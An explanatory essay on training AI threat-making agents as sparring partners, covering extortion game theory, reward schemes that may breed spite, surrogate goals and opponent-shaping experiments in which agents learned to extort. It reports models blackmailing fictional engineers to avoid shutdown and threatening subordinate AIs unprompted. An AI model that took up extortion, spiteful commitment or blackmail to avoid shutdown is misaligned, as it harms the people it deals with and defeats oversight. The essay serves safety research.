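# Hazards of deliberately training capable threat-making agents as sparring partners

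## What a threat is and why a developer would train an agent to make one

AI agents increasingly act on behalf of people and companies. They negotiate meeting times, review code and approve or reject proposals. Baumann argued in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that other AI systems might have an incentive to extort an agent that controls important financial or economic resources. A developer who worries about this can use adversarial training, in which the agent trains against an opponent, or sparring partner, that searches for its weaknesses. For extortion, the opponent would be a second agent rewarded for successful threats.

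The developer then owns a system that has practised extortion, and the question is whether the protection justifies that. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model specifically to extort for this purpose, so the answer has to come from theory and related experiments.

### Threats, extortion and bargaining

A threat is a promise to harm someone unless they comply, where keeping the promise also leaves the one who made it worse off. Extortion is using a threat to get something the victim would not otherwise give. Execution is carrying out the threatened harm after the victim refuses. The threat-maker is the agent a developer trains to issue threats, and the target is the agent the developer trains to withstand them and intends to deploy.

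Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a simple case. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice spends nothing. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of a book by the economist Thomas Schelling, points out that a successful threat never has to be carried out, whereas a successful promise has to be kept, so anyone who makes threats well gives up little by making them. But if Bob refuses, pressing the button only loses Alice $500, so he may doubt that she will do it. Schelling's answer, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes*, is that the threatener must "rearrange or display his own incentives" until it looks as though he would want to carry out the threat.

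Extortion has the same payoff structure as haggling over a price, since the two sides negotiate an amount that leaves both better off than the worst case. Baumann distinguishes them by a default option, roughly what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both parties above the default, whereas an extorter threatens to push the other party below it, usually in a way that would also hurt the extorter. A good bargain attracts more trade, but giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, so meeting a $10,000 demand may end up costing well over $10,000.

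People disagree about defaults, however, and each side has an interest in shifting them. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like blackmail, but the couple may have strayed into a shot of someone else, and he may be charging a fee to suppress it. The legal scholar Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposed a test for such cases: a threat is unlawfully coercive when the threatened action would not have occurred if threats were impossible. A developer can build the default into a training environment, but a deployed agent has to infer it, and if it infers badly it will treat a supplier's "we have another buyer" as extortion and refuse ordinary business.

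Researchers who measure threats by AI agents define them differently. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, define coercion as changing an agent's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. Their definition does not require the target to be able to suffer, since an AI agent still depends on its tools, task and performance record. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, uses a narrower definition of blackmail in its scoring. The model must contact the person and imply that it will leak their personal information unless they comply. Passing the information to somebody else counts as reporting.

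### How current models respond to threats

Whether a developer needs a sparring partner depends on how badly its agent already handles threats, and the evidence on that is mixed. In three of the environments that Smith and colleagues built, one agent asked a reviewing agent to approve a defective proposal. It had tools to penalize the reviewer or put a named human at greater risk of harm. On average, instructing it to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.72 percentage points, compared with 31.20 points for instructing it to deceive. In one environment, instructing it to coerce made no detectable difference. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and stated that it had no bearing on their assessment 77% of the time. Reviewers never cited the threat as a reason in their approval messages, so some of those approvals may have resulted more from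 the arguments that accompanied the threats.

These reviewers had a written policy to apply and no property to protect, so they could easily refuse. In a scheduling task where both sides wanted a meeting, agents instructed to coerce got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs. Another 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting, though a shorter limit on conversation length may have inflated that share.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) worked with older models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless ones, such as "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas", and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A developer whose model already refuses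 to give in to any threat gains little from a threat-maker, except perhaps confirmation. The case for training one depends on models that give in some of the time, in circumstances the developer has not foreseen.

### Why a learner pays, and when refusal wins

A constructed example shows how training can produce a readiness to pay. The threat-maker demands something worth 3 points to either side.

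| What happens | Target | Threat-maker |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −3 | +3 |
| Threat, refusal and execution | −10 | −1 |

If the threat-maker backs down after a refusal, both sides stay at 0. These numbers meet Armstrong's conditions for extortion. Surrender is the extorter's best outcome and leaves the victim below the default, while carrying out the threat leaves both below the default. The −10 separates this case from a hard bargain, in which the worst either side can do is walk away.

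Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent plays an episode, which in this example is one demand and whatever follows. A program scores the result with a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions with higher reward become more likely. The resulting pattern of behaviour is called the agent's policy.

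Suppose the threat-maker makes a threat in every episode and carries it out whenever the target refuses. The target tries both responses and gets −3 for paying and −10 for refusing. An algorithm that scores each episode separately will push the target towards paying, which is the correct choice within the episode. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Implicit extortion* that paying a committed extorter typically has the best consequences in the case at hand, but that a policy of paying is a bad mistake because it leads to further extortion. The extorter doesn't need to announce a threat, as long as harm reliably follows refusal.

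In Christiano's example, a manipulator demands $100 at a time and, after a refusal, spends $500 to cause $150 of trouble. A trained learner still refuses about one time in ten, because such algorithms keep trying alternatives. Over ten demands, the manipulator therefore collects about $900 and spends about $500, for a profit of about $400.

Refusing only some of the time does not help the target much either. In the constructed example, if the target refuses in a fraction q of episodes, the threat-maker's average payoff is 3(1 − q) − q, or 3 − 4q, which stays above zero until the target refuses three times in four. A target that refuses half the time therefore suffers a great deal of harm and is still worth threatening.

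Refusing can become the better policy if the threat-maker also learns. Against a target that always refuses, the threat-maker earns −1 for each threat it carries out and 0 for making no threat, so training makes its threats rarer. If it carries out n threats and then stops, the refusing target loses 10n over N episodes, while a target that always pays would lose 3N. Refusing is therefore better when 10n is less than 3N. Over 100 episodes, this means the threat-maker must stop after at most 29 executed threats.

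The threat-maker won't necessarily give up first. If it executes its threat m times before the target starts giving in, it loses m and gains 3(N − m), which is a profit whenever m is below three quarters of N. Over 100 episodes, it can execute 74 times and still profit, while the target can endure only 29 executions and still do better than by giving in every time. Baumann finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can read each other's source code. The threat-maker might foresee a refusal and leave the target alone, but the target might equally foresee a firm commitment to execute and give in.

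The target can learn from consequences that refusing is to its advantage only if the adversary adapts and the target's reward covers the whole series of episodes. An algorithm that scores each episode separately still compares −3 with −10. Christiano doubted that ordinary reinforcement learning could teach this in the real world, where the harm from a reputation for paying arrives more slowly than the agent's policy changes. In a training environment, the developer at least controls the length of the series.

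A fixed list of threats cannot teach this lesson. If every refused threat is carried out, the target loses 10 points each time for as long as training lasts, because the list stays the same whatever the target does. If no refused threat is carried out, the target loses nothing by refusing and learns that threats are bluffs, which will be wrong the first time it faces an opponent that means them.

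A developer could object that there are safer ways to get the same behaviour. One is to write down the right answers and train on those. Oesterheld and colleagues did something close to this. They wrote 101 threat scenarios, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on example responses to 69 of them and tested it on the other 32. Part of the training was to ignore pointless threats. Another way is to use a short script that makes threats, carries out a few of them and stops once the target has refused often enough. The script responds to the target's policy, and nobody could do much harm with it.

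Neither of them searches for what will work on a particular target, whereas a capable threat-maker can find the phrasing, timing or disguise that makes that target give in. Christiano describes a manipulator that runs a smear campaign every time a company tries to change its product. The company may be unable to distinguish this from the reaction of customers who dislike change. A developer can't list threats she hasn't thought of, so the case for a capable threat-maker, rather than a merely adaptive one, depends on how useful that search is.

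### Co-training, step by step

Co-training means training the threat-maker and the target at the same time, so that each adapts to the other.

1. The developer takes two language models, or two copies of one, and gives each a role and some simulated assets.
2. The pair plays a batch of episodes. The threat-maker chooses whether to threaten and how, the target answers, and after a refusal the threat-maker chooses whether to execute. All the harm is simulated.
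3. A program scores both sides, with the target's score summed over a long series against the same opponent.
4. The training algorithm adjusts both sets of weights. Threats that brought payment become more likely and threats that cost the threat-maker a point become less so, while the target shifts towards the answers that lost it least over the series.
5. The updated pair plays the next batch. Threats that have stopped working grow rare, so the target mostly meets the ones it still handles badly.
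6. The developer stops, tests the target against unfamiliar opponents and deploys it. The threat-maker is left over, and the developer has to delete it or guard it (OpenAI kept GPT-Red, an attack model that it trained, internal).

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the mechanism behind the fifth step. Agents exploit each other's weaknesses, which forces each of them to fix its own and learn new skills, creating a curriculum that no human had to write. The builders of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, relied on this effect. It also produces unintended skills. In one experiment described in the report, an agent learned to manipulate the others through a shared communication channel. The report recommends testing agents against diverse opponents, including adversarial ones, because many results on multi-agent learning assume that all the agents learn in similar ways. A target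 trained against a single threat-maker may have learned only how to beat that one.

In one variant, the attacker is frozen, so its weights stay the same while the target trains. It may vary its words within a conversation, but refusals in earlier episodes will not make it threaten less unless it can read a record of them. Without that record, it is no better than the fixed list for showing the target whether refusal discourages threats. In another variant, self-play, attacker and defender learn from games against each other, sometimes as one model in two roles. When they share weights, the developer deploys a model that has itself been trained in extortion.

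### Four hazards

People with access to the threat-maker could use it against real victims. Its weights, or the knowledge of how to train another, could leak. Training could also make it ruthless or spiteful (preferring to frustrate what others want) in situations very different from sparring. The target, after being threatened in thousands of episodes, could learn to make threats itself.

The worry about the target holds even if it does not imitate the opponent. Baumann gives Bob a button too, one that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, pressing hers costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. Counterthreats therefore deter, and a target rewarded for deterring extortion may discover them if the environment allows it. Baumann concedes that preparing counterthreats may look exactly like preparing threats.

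Some models make threats without such training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* reports that some current models, unprompted, threaten a subordinate AI that refuses a task. A target that makes threats after co-training may therefore have already had the tendency, and only a comparison with the same model before training would show whether it did.

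## What reward for threatening selects for, in theory

A developer who builds a threat-maker wants an agent that threatens people to get paid. Training may instead produce an agent whose goal is to do harm, depending partly on how she calculates the reward. Nobody seems to have compared reward schemes for a threat-maker experimentally, so this argument rests on game theory and on arithmetic with the payoffs above.

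### How training could produce spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. By this definition, an agent that values revenge is spiteful, but one that punishes only to deter future offenders isn't. The paper describes four ways training could produce spite, and all of them apply to a threat-maker.

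Spite can work as a commitment device. A threat-maker that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to carry out a threat after the target refuses, so a target that has learned this will refuse. If the threat-maker values the harm itself, it will carry out the threat anyway, and a target that has learned to expect this will pay. Spite can therefore earn an agent more money even when the developer rewards only money. This depends on whether others can observe the spite, and Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can see them. A target in co-training can't see its opponent's preferences directly, but it meets the same opponent thousands of times and can probably infer them from a long record of executed threats.

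Extortion also resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The more likely one driver is to keep going, the less the other gains by keeping going too, just as a target gains less by refusing the more certain the threatener is to carry out the threat. Macé and colleagues cite models in which games with this property select for spiteful players.

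A model may also acquire a preference for retaliation by imitating people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Language models already learn from human text, and a developer might add transcripts of human extorters to start the threat-maker's training. A review of research on revenge, which Macé and colleagues quote, reports that people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, and that they fit the punishment to the original offence more than to what would deter another one. A threat-maker that copied this behaviour would carry out threats when it had nothing to gain.

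Spite can also come from a failure to generalize. Training corrects only the behaviour that occurs. If the target gives in every time, the threat-maker never has to carry out the threat, and training never corrects how much harm it would do to someone who refused. Macé and colleagues make this point about "grim trigger", a strategy of punishing a single betrayal forever. If fear of the punishment keeps everyone cooperating, the punishment never happens, so training never softens it. They add that a wish to punish may be simpler for a network to learn than a calculation of which punishments are useful.

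When co-training succeeds, the target refuses to give in to threats and the threat-maker stops making them. The threat-maker then gets no further training in how to respond to refusal, so it may look harmless at the end of training and still respond to a refusal as harshly as it did before the threats stopped.

### Comparing reward schemes

The developer has the most control over the remaining route, which Macé and colleagues call spite as a direct proxy for reward. If harming others raises an agent's score, an agent that wants to harm them will tend to score well. The table applies three reward schemes to the constructed example, in which payment moves 3 points from the target to the threat-maker, and carrying out the threat takes 10 points from the target and 1 from the threat-maker.

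| Threat-maker's reward | No threat | Target pays | Target refuses, threat-maker executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| Its own payoff minus the target's | 0 | +6 | +9 |
| The negative of the target's payoff | 0 | +3 | +10 |

Only a threat-maker scored on its own payoff scores higher by collecting the money than by doing the harm. Under the other two schemes, it scores highest by carrying out the threat. If the agent can choose how much to demand, it can ask for 11 points, which a sensible target will refuse because it would lose only 10 if the threat were carried out. The agent can then execute the threat. If the rules allow it to execute after payment, it will do that too, because taking the money and doing the harm scores 15 under the second scheme and 13 under the third.

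This also spoils the target's training. Against an opponent that harms the target whether or not it pays, paying loses 13 points and refusing loses 10, so the target learns to refuse. It has learned only that paying doesn't prevent harm, which is false of an extorter who keeps his word, but a developer who looked only at the refusal rate would count the training as a success. If the rules forbid harm after payment and the price stays at 3, the target loses 3 by paying and 10 by refusing. Refusing never makes threats rarer, because the threat-maker profits each time it carries one out, so the target learns to pay.

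Attacker-defender training commonly uses a zero-sum reward, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. That suits an attack that either gets through or doesn't, but extortion needs an outcome that both sides want to avoid, and a zero-sum game has none. An agent that gains from carrying out the harm isn't really making a threat, because it has no reason to hold back if the victim complies.

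Mixing the schemes is also unsafe. Suppose the reward is the threat-maker's own payoff plus some fraction *w* of what the target loses. Payment scores 3 + 3*w* and execution scores −1 + 10*w*. Once *w* exceeds 0.1, execution beats backing down, so the threat-maker carries out every threat that the target refuses. Once *w* exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57), execution also beats payment. Between those values the agent is a very effective extorter, because it prefers money but never bluffs. Its preferences would work as a commitment device, and a small weight on harm is enough to produce them.

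A developer might also introduce spite by accident, through the way she picks winners. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld explains that in a tournament that rewards players by rank, a player gains by pushing an opponent below it, and may even give up a little of its own score to do so. With only two players, the contest is zero-sum. He proposes splitting the players into two groups, so that each player competes only against the other group and is ranked only within its own. A developer who trains several threat-makers and keeps the best could do the same, ranking them against each other by what they earn and never against the targets they threaten. The scores would be less informative, because each agent would meet fewer kinds of opponent.

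Macé and colleagues suggest going further and giving agents some reward for benefiting others. In the constructed example, a threat-maker that counts half of the target's losses against itself gets 1.5 for a payment and −6 for carrying out the threat. Threatening then stops being worthwhile once the target refuses more than one time in five, instead of three times in four. This agent is gentler, but it is a worse sparring partner because it gives up before the target has had much practice.

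It is unclear whether a developer could start with a harsh reward and correct it later. Macé and colleagues suggest that the motives an agent picks up early in training might become its lasting goals, in which case a later change of reward may come too late. They also consider the possibility that only the final reward and the network's built-in biases matter, in which case the change could work. They aren't confident that developers can reduce spite in misaligned systems at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the UK charity that published their essay, now studies spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models.

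A developer could at least test the trained threat-maker for spite by having a target refuse its demand in the last episode of a series, when there are no later targets to intimidate. An agent that pursues only money should back down. An agent that carries out its threat may be spiteful, or it may be repeating out of habit what was rewarded in earlier episodes.

### The threat-maker that always executes

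Rewarding the threat-maker on its own payoff is the safest of the three schemes, but the developer still has to decide how many episodes to add up. If the algorithm scores each episode separately, the threat-maker loses one point and gains nothing by carrying out a threat, so it learns to bluff.

If the algorithm adds up the reward over many targets, and those targets can learn how the threat-maker treated others, carrying out a threat can earn more reward later. Carrying out a threat loses 1 point and each payment gains 3, so it raises the expected total if it leads to more than a third of an extra payment on average. A threat-maker that carries out its threats against the first 20 of 100 targets and then collects from the other 80 earns 220 points. One that backs down earns nothing once the targets know about it. Training on the total can therefore favour a rule of always carrying out threats.

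If an agent follows this rule no matter how its victims respond, a victim never gains by refusing. Refusing was the better policy in the earlier calculation only because the threat-maker eventually stopped.

A threat-maker that is still learning would stop making threats if more than three quarters of its victims refused. But one target among a hundred changes the refusal rate by only one percentage point and bears the whole loss of 10, while most of the benefit goes to the others. A developer who deploys thousands of copies of one model can change the rate more, because the copies all refuse together. If the copies are only a small share of the potential victims, though, refusing protects them only if the threat-maker can recognize them and decides to leave them alone. It may instead carry out its threats against them to intimidate other victims who are watching.

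The policy a target should learn therefore depends on which extorters it will meet after deployment. Suppose a share *p* of extorters always carry out their threats when refused, and the rest give up after doing so 10 times. Over 100 demands, a target that always pays loses 300 points. A target that always refuses loses 1,000 points to an extorter who never gives up and 100 to one who does, so refusing is better on average only if *p* is below about 22%.

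Refusing 10 times and then paying if the executions continue loses 370 points to a committed extorter and still only 100 to the kind that gives up. On the same assumptions, this beats always paying as long as *p* is below about 74%. But an extorter that knows about this policy has a good reason to hold out, because it loses a total of 10 points on the first 10 executions and then collects 270. The flexible policy thus creates more of the committed extorters it was meant to cope with, which is the main argument for refusing without exception.

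Nobody knows what *p* will be. A criminal with many other potential victims may well move on, but more capable agents won't necessarily be more flexible. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands are incompatible, but such a promise invites the other side to demand more, so each may keep its commitment unconditional. A developer who trains only against threat-makers that give up assumes that *p* is close to zero.

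One objection to making agents less spiteful is that other agents may exploit them. Threatening an agent known to enjoy revenge is a bad idea, so an agent known to be mild may get worse offers. Macé and colleagues accept this but expect the effect to be small, because other agents may not know what shaped the agent's preferences or may have already committed to a course of action. They also think that reducing spite would matter most where alignment has failed, in which case the agent that becomes easier to exploit is misaligned.

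The last part of this reply does not help much with the target, which the developer hopes will be aligned. The rest is more persuasive, because strangers who meet a deployed agent know far less about it than a training partner does. The objection hardly matters for the threat-maker, since nobody means to deploy that agent. If the developer makes the threat-maker milder, she loses only some of its value as a sparring partner.

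### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are a way to limit the harm from executed threats without requiring the target to refuse. The developer gives her agent an additional goal that she doesn't care about herself, hoping that extorters will threaten that goal instead. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann published the first account in 2017. Baumann's example is the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the goal shouldn't interfere with the agent's ordinary work.

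In the constructed example, suppose the target treats the threat-maker burning one point of its own money as if it were the usual 10-point harm. The threat-maker can now threaten to burn a point unless the target pays. The target gives in as often as before, so the threat-maker earns as much. When the target refuses and the threat-maker carries out the threat, the threat-maker still loses 1 point, but the developer loses nothing instead of 10. The developer still loses 3 whenever her agent pays, and Baumann says surrogate goals don't solve this part of the problem.

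A surrogate goal works only if the extorter has no preference between threatening to burn money and threatening real harm. Carrying out either threat lowers the threat-maker's own payoff by 1 point, but real harm also takes 10 points from the developer, while burning money takes none. If the threat-maker's reward is its own payoff minus the developer's, burning money scores −1 and real harm scores +9, so it will ignore the surrogate goal. A threat-maker with this zero-sum reward would be no use for training an agent to use a surrogate goal, and a surrogate goal could not deflect an extorter that had become spiteful.

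Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money (a surrogate threat) like an ordinary threat. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked best, followed closely by a three-step method in which the model checks the text for a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fresh context matters because a model that knows no real harm will follow may be less inclined to give in.

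They also checked 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was threatening anyone. On a rough conversion of their error measure, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The results are encouraging, but the models could only give in or not, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. An agent that could call the police or run a counter-campaign would find it harder to work out the equivalent response.

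The threatener also has to believe that the target holds the surrogate goal. Baumann notes that an agent that has already adopted a surrogate goal has an incentive to keep it secret, since publicity invites threats against that goal, so it is easier to announce the change beforehand. The surrogate threat should also be neither more nor less attractive to the threatener than the original. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) finds that the target's bargaining position gets worse if the threatener does better by executing the surrogate threat than the original. If the threatener lost only half a point by burning money, for example, threatening would stay profitable until the target refused six times in seven, instead of three times in four. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat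 is.

A more basic objection is that people behave differently once they know the protection exists. With a surrogate goal, the developer loses nothing if a threat is carried out but loses 3 points if her agent gives in, so she wants it to refuse every time. An extorter that expects this will go back to threatening real harm. Even if nobody plans the change, agents that refuse surrogate threats will gradually replace those that take them seriously if developers keep whichever agents lose them the least money. The method works as intended only if everyone keeps bargaining as though it didn't exist, which is hard to verify and sustain.

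### Safe Pareto improvements

The same difficulty affects safe Pareto improvements, the broader class of agreements to which surrogate goals belong. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Before playing, they sign a binding agreement to play a symbolic version of the game and convert its result into real actions and payments. The agreement turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5.

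A crash now gives each player −2, a win gives 5, a loss gives 3, and a double swerve gives each player 4. When the symbolic game ends in a crash, the players don't always have to crash for real, because they can draw lots between a real crash and a double swerve. Since the conversion is the same for every outcome, both players face the same strategic choices as before and should make them in the same way. Neither does worse in any outcome, so they can sign without agreeing on who would have won.

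Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if players can sell an outside party a contract that depends on the result, such improvements exist in essentially every game that isn't constant-sum. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so one can gain only if the other loses. A threat-maker rewarded with the negative of the target's payoff is playing a constant-sum game with the target. The choice of reward therefore determines whether the two sides have anything to agree on.

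The theory assumes that both sides can bind themselves, but today's AI agents mostly can't do this in a way that strangers can check. Even if they could, DiGiovanni warns that agents may make higher demands because they expect the agreement to soften any conflict, and that others will then refuse to sign. One possible safeguard is for an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter one is to make the demands it would have made had it known the other side would stay out. DiGiovanni leaves open which is necessary. Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, or, according to a summary in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* list, worry about how aggressive they appear.

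The agenda proposes tests for whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. DiGiovanni cautions that attempts to prevent such commitments "could have large and negative off-target effects", such as delaying commitments that would have helped. Partly for that reason, the Center focuses on narrow errors of reasoning rather than broad patterns of bargaining. Co-training a target to refuse threats changes a broad pattern of bargaining, so the caution applies more strongly to it.

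A developer can combine a surrogate goal with a refusal policy, but Baumann recommends adopting the surrogate goal first, so that if an extorter punishes the agent for its refusal policy, the punishment falls on something harmless. During co-training, the target's reward would then have to count an executed surrogate threat as a loss of 10 points, because a reward based on the developer's real losses would teach the target to ignore surrogate threats. Oesterheld and colleagues got their results without any threat-maker, so a developer worried mainly about executed threats could start with their approach.

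## Experiments in repeated games where agents learn to extort

Some agents trained only on their own payoff have learned to extort in simple games that the same two players repeat many times. These games are much cruder than the threats a developer would worry about, but they show which features of training produce extortion.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on earlier rounds. The best-known rule of this kind, tit-for-tat, copies the opponent's last move.

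Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force an unequal split on the other. Let P be the payoff each gets when both defect. The extorter picks a factor k, and over a long game its strategy guarantees that, on average,

(own payoff − P) = k × (other's payoff − P)

whatever the other player does. The extorter only has to remember the last round, and a longer memory doesn't help its opponent. For k = 3, one such strategy is:

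| Last round | Extorter's payoff | Other's payoff | (Extorter's − 1) − 3 × (other's − 1) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Extorter cooperated, other defected | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Extorter defected, other cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but the table also shows why the strategy works. The fourth column measures how far each round departs from a three-to-one split. If the extorter has just cooperated, its chance of cooperating drops from 1 by either 4/26 or 13/26. If it has just defected, the chance rises from 0 by 7/26 or stays at 0. Each change equals the number in the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game the extorter switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so the changes average out to zero. The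 fourth column must therefore average zero too, as the equation requires.

The other player can therefore raise its own payoff only by raising the extorter's three times as much. If the other player always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and earns 41/11 (about 3.73), while the other player gets 21/11 (about 1.91). If the other player cooperates at random half the time, the payoffs are about 2.56 and 1.52, and if it always defects, both get 1. A learner that tries only to raise its own score will tend to cooperate fully in the end. Press and Dyson simulated this ten times with k = 5, and each time the learner gave the extorter the maximum of 3.94 and got 1.59. But the extorter can't raise k without limit, because as k grows, the other player's best payoff falls towards 1 and it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

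A player who understands the strategy can refuse by defecting until the extorter offers a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Refusing doesn't help if the extorter has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", just as it doesn't help against a threat-maker that always carries out its threats.

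When the extorter can give way, the prisoner's dilemma favours the victim much more than the constructed example did. Suppose the extorter eventually settles for mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points a round. Over 100 rounds, the other player can defect for 54 and still do better than by submitting throughout. The extorter can hold out for only 26 before it would have done better to cooperate from the start. In the constructed example, the target could endure 29 executed threats and the threat-maker 74. When the other player refuses in the prisoner's dilemma, the extorter loses 2.73 points a round and the other player only 0.91, whereas an executed threat leaves the target 7 points worse off than paying and the threat-maker 4 points worse off than collecting. An agent that learned to hold out in the prisoner's dilemma might therefore be overconfident when it met a real threat.

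Whether Press and Dyson's strategies are extortion in Baumann's sense is also debatable, because the answer depends on which outcome counts as the default. If the default is mutual defection, the victim scores 1.91 instead of 1 and has merely accepted a bad bargain. The victim does worse than the default only if the two players would otherwise have cooperated.

### Agents that discover extortion

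Most learning agents are what researchers call naive learners, which treat their opponent as a fixed part of the environment even when the opponent is learning too. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up always defecting. Opponent shaping instead trains an agent to influence what its opponent learns.

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues developed a method called M-FOS. The agent chooses a new policy for each episode, and the opponent updates its own policy between episodes. After 100 episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the agent solely to increase its own total payoff. The agent gets no model of how its opponent learns.

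In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, so M-FOS did more damage than Press and Dyson's strategies can. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the opponent was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The naive learner changed its policy in small steps, too slowly to keep up with these switches.

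Lu and colleagues then tested M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and calculate the best response. M-FOS could no longer profit from its opponent's slow learning, but it still averaged −0.71. The two agents' payoffs fell almost on a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as Press and Dyson's equation predicts. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this form of extortion.

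Other methods gave similar results. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), all the shaping methods compared in the prisoner's dilemma reached extortion-like policies against naive learners. Such policies also appeared in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid and each loses points when the other picks up its coins.

Lu and colleagues also ran Chicken, which is closer to a real threat because a driver who keeps going may crash too. Both drivers lost 100 points in a crash. If only one swerved, that driver lost 1 point and the other gained 1. M-FOS earned 0.97 against a naive learner, almost the maximum. An older shaping method called LOLA typically went straight after a single update, which worked against most opponents, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

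LOLA also beat M-FOS, by 0.87 to −0.94. M-FOS had to start from a random policy, while LOLA committed almost immediately. Once Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its starting policy, M-FOS won by 0.5 to −1.5. The agent that committed first won, and when both agents committed, they crashed. DiGiovanni fears roughly this outcome from AI systems that lock in their demands before checking what others have done.

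### Language models and agents that learn in context

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) describe *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* as the first study of opponent shaping with language models. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, played five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy updated its weights after each episode, while the other, the shaper, updated only after all five and so learned from how its opponent had changed. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

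Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 1 point each per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and left its opponent with 0.10. In Chicken, ordinary learners averaged 2 each over many runs because the winner varied. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and from then on earned 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that the extra information alone didn't explain the shaper's success.

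The prisoner's dilemma result isn't a successful threat, because a player who gets 0.10 would gain by defecting, whatever the shaper did next. Training had taught that player to cooperate with an opponent that almost always defected. The shaper had exploited a weakness in the learning process, much as M-FOS did with its naive learner. A target with that weakness needs a better training algorithm more than practice at refusing threats.

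When Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same method but changed the shaper's reward so that it was highest for mutual cooperation, every run ended in mutual cooperation, even though the opponent still had the ordinary payoffs. The ability to steer another learner therefore doesn't have to lead to extortion.

Language models not trained to shape their opponents seem to behave fairly well. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which such models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 established strategies. The models scored about as well as the best of these strategies and were nice, generous and quick to respond to provocation.

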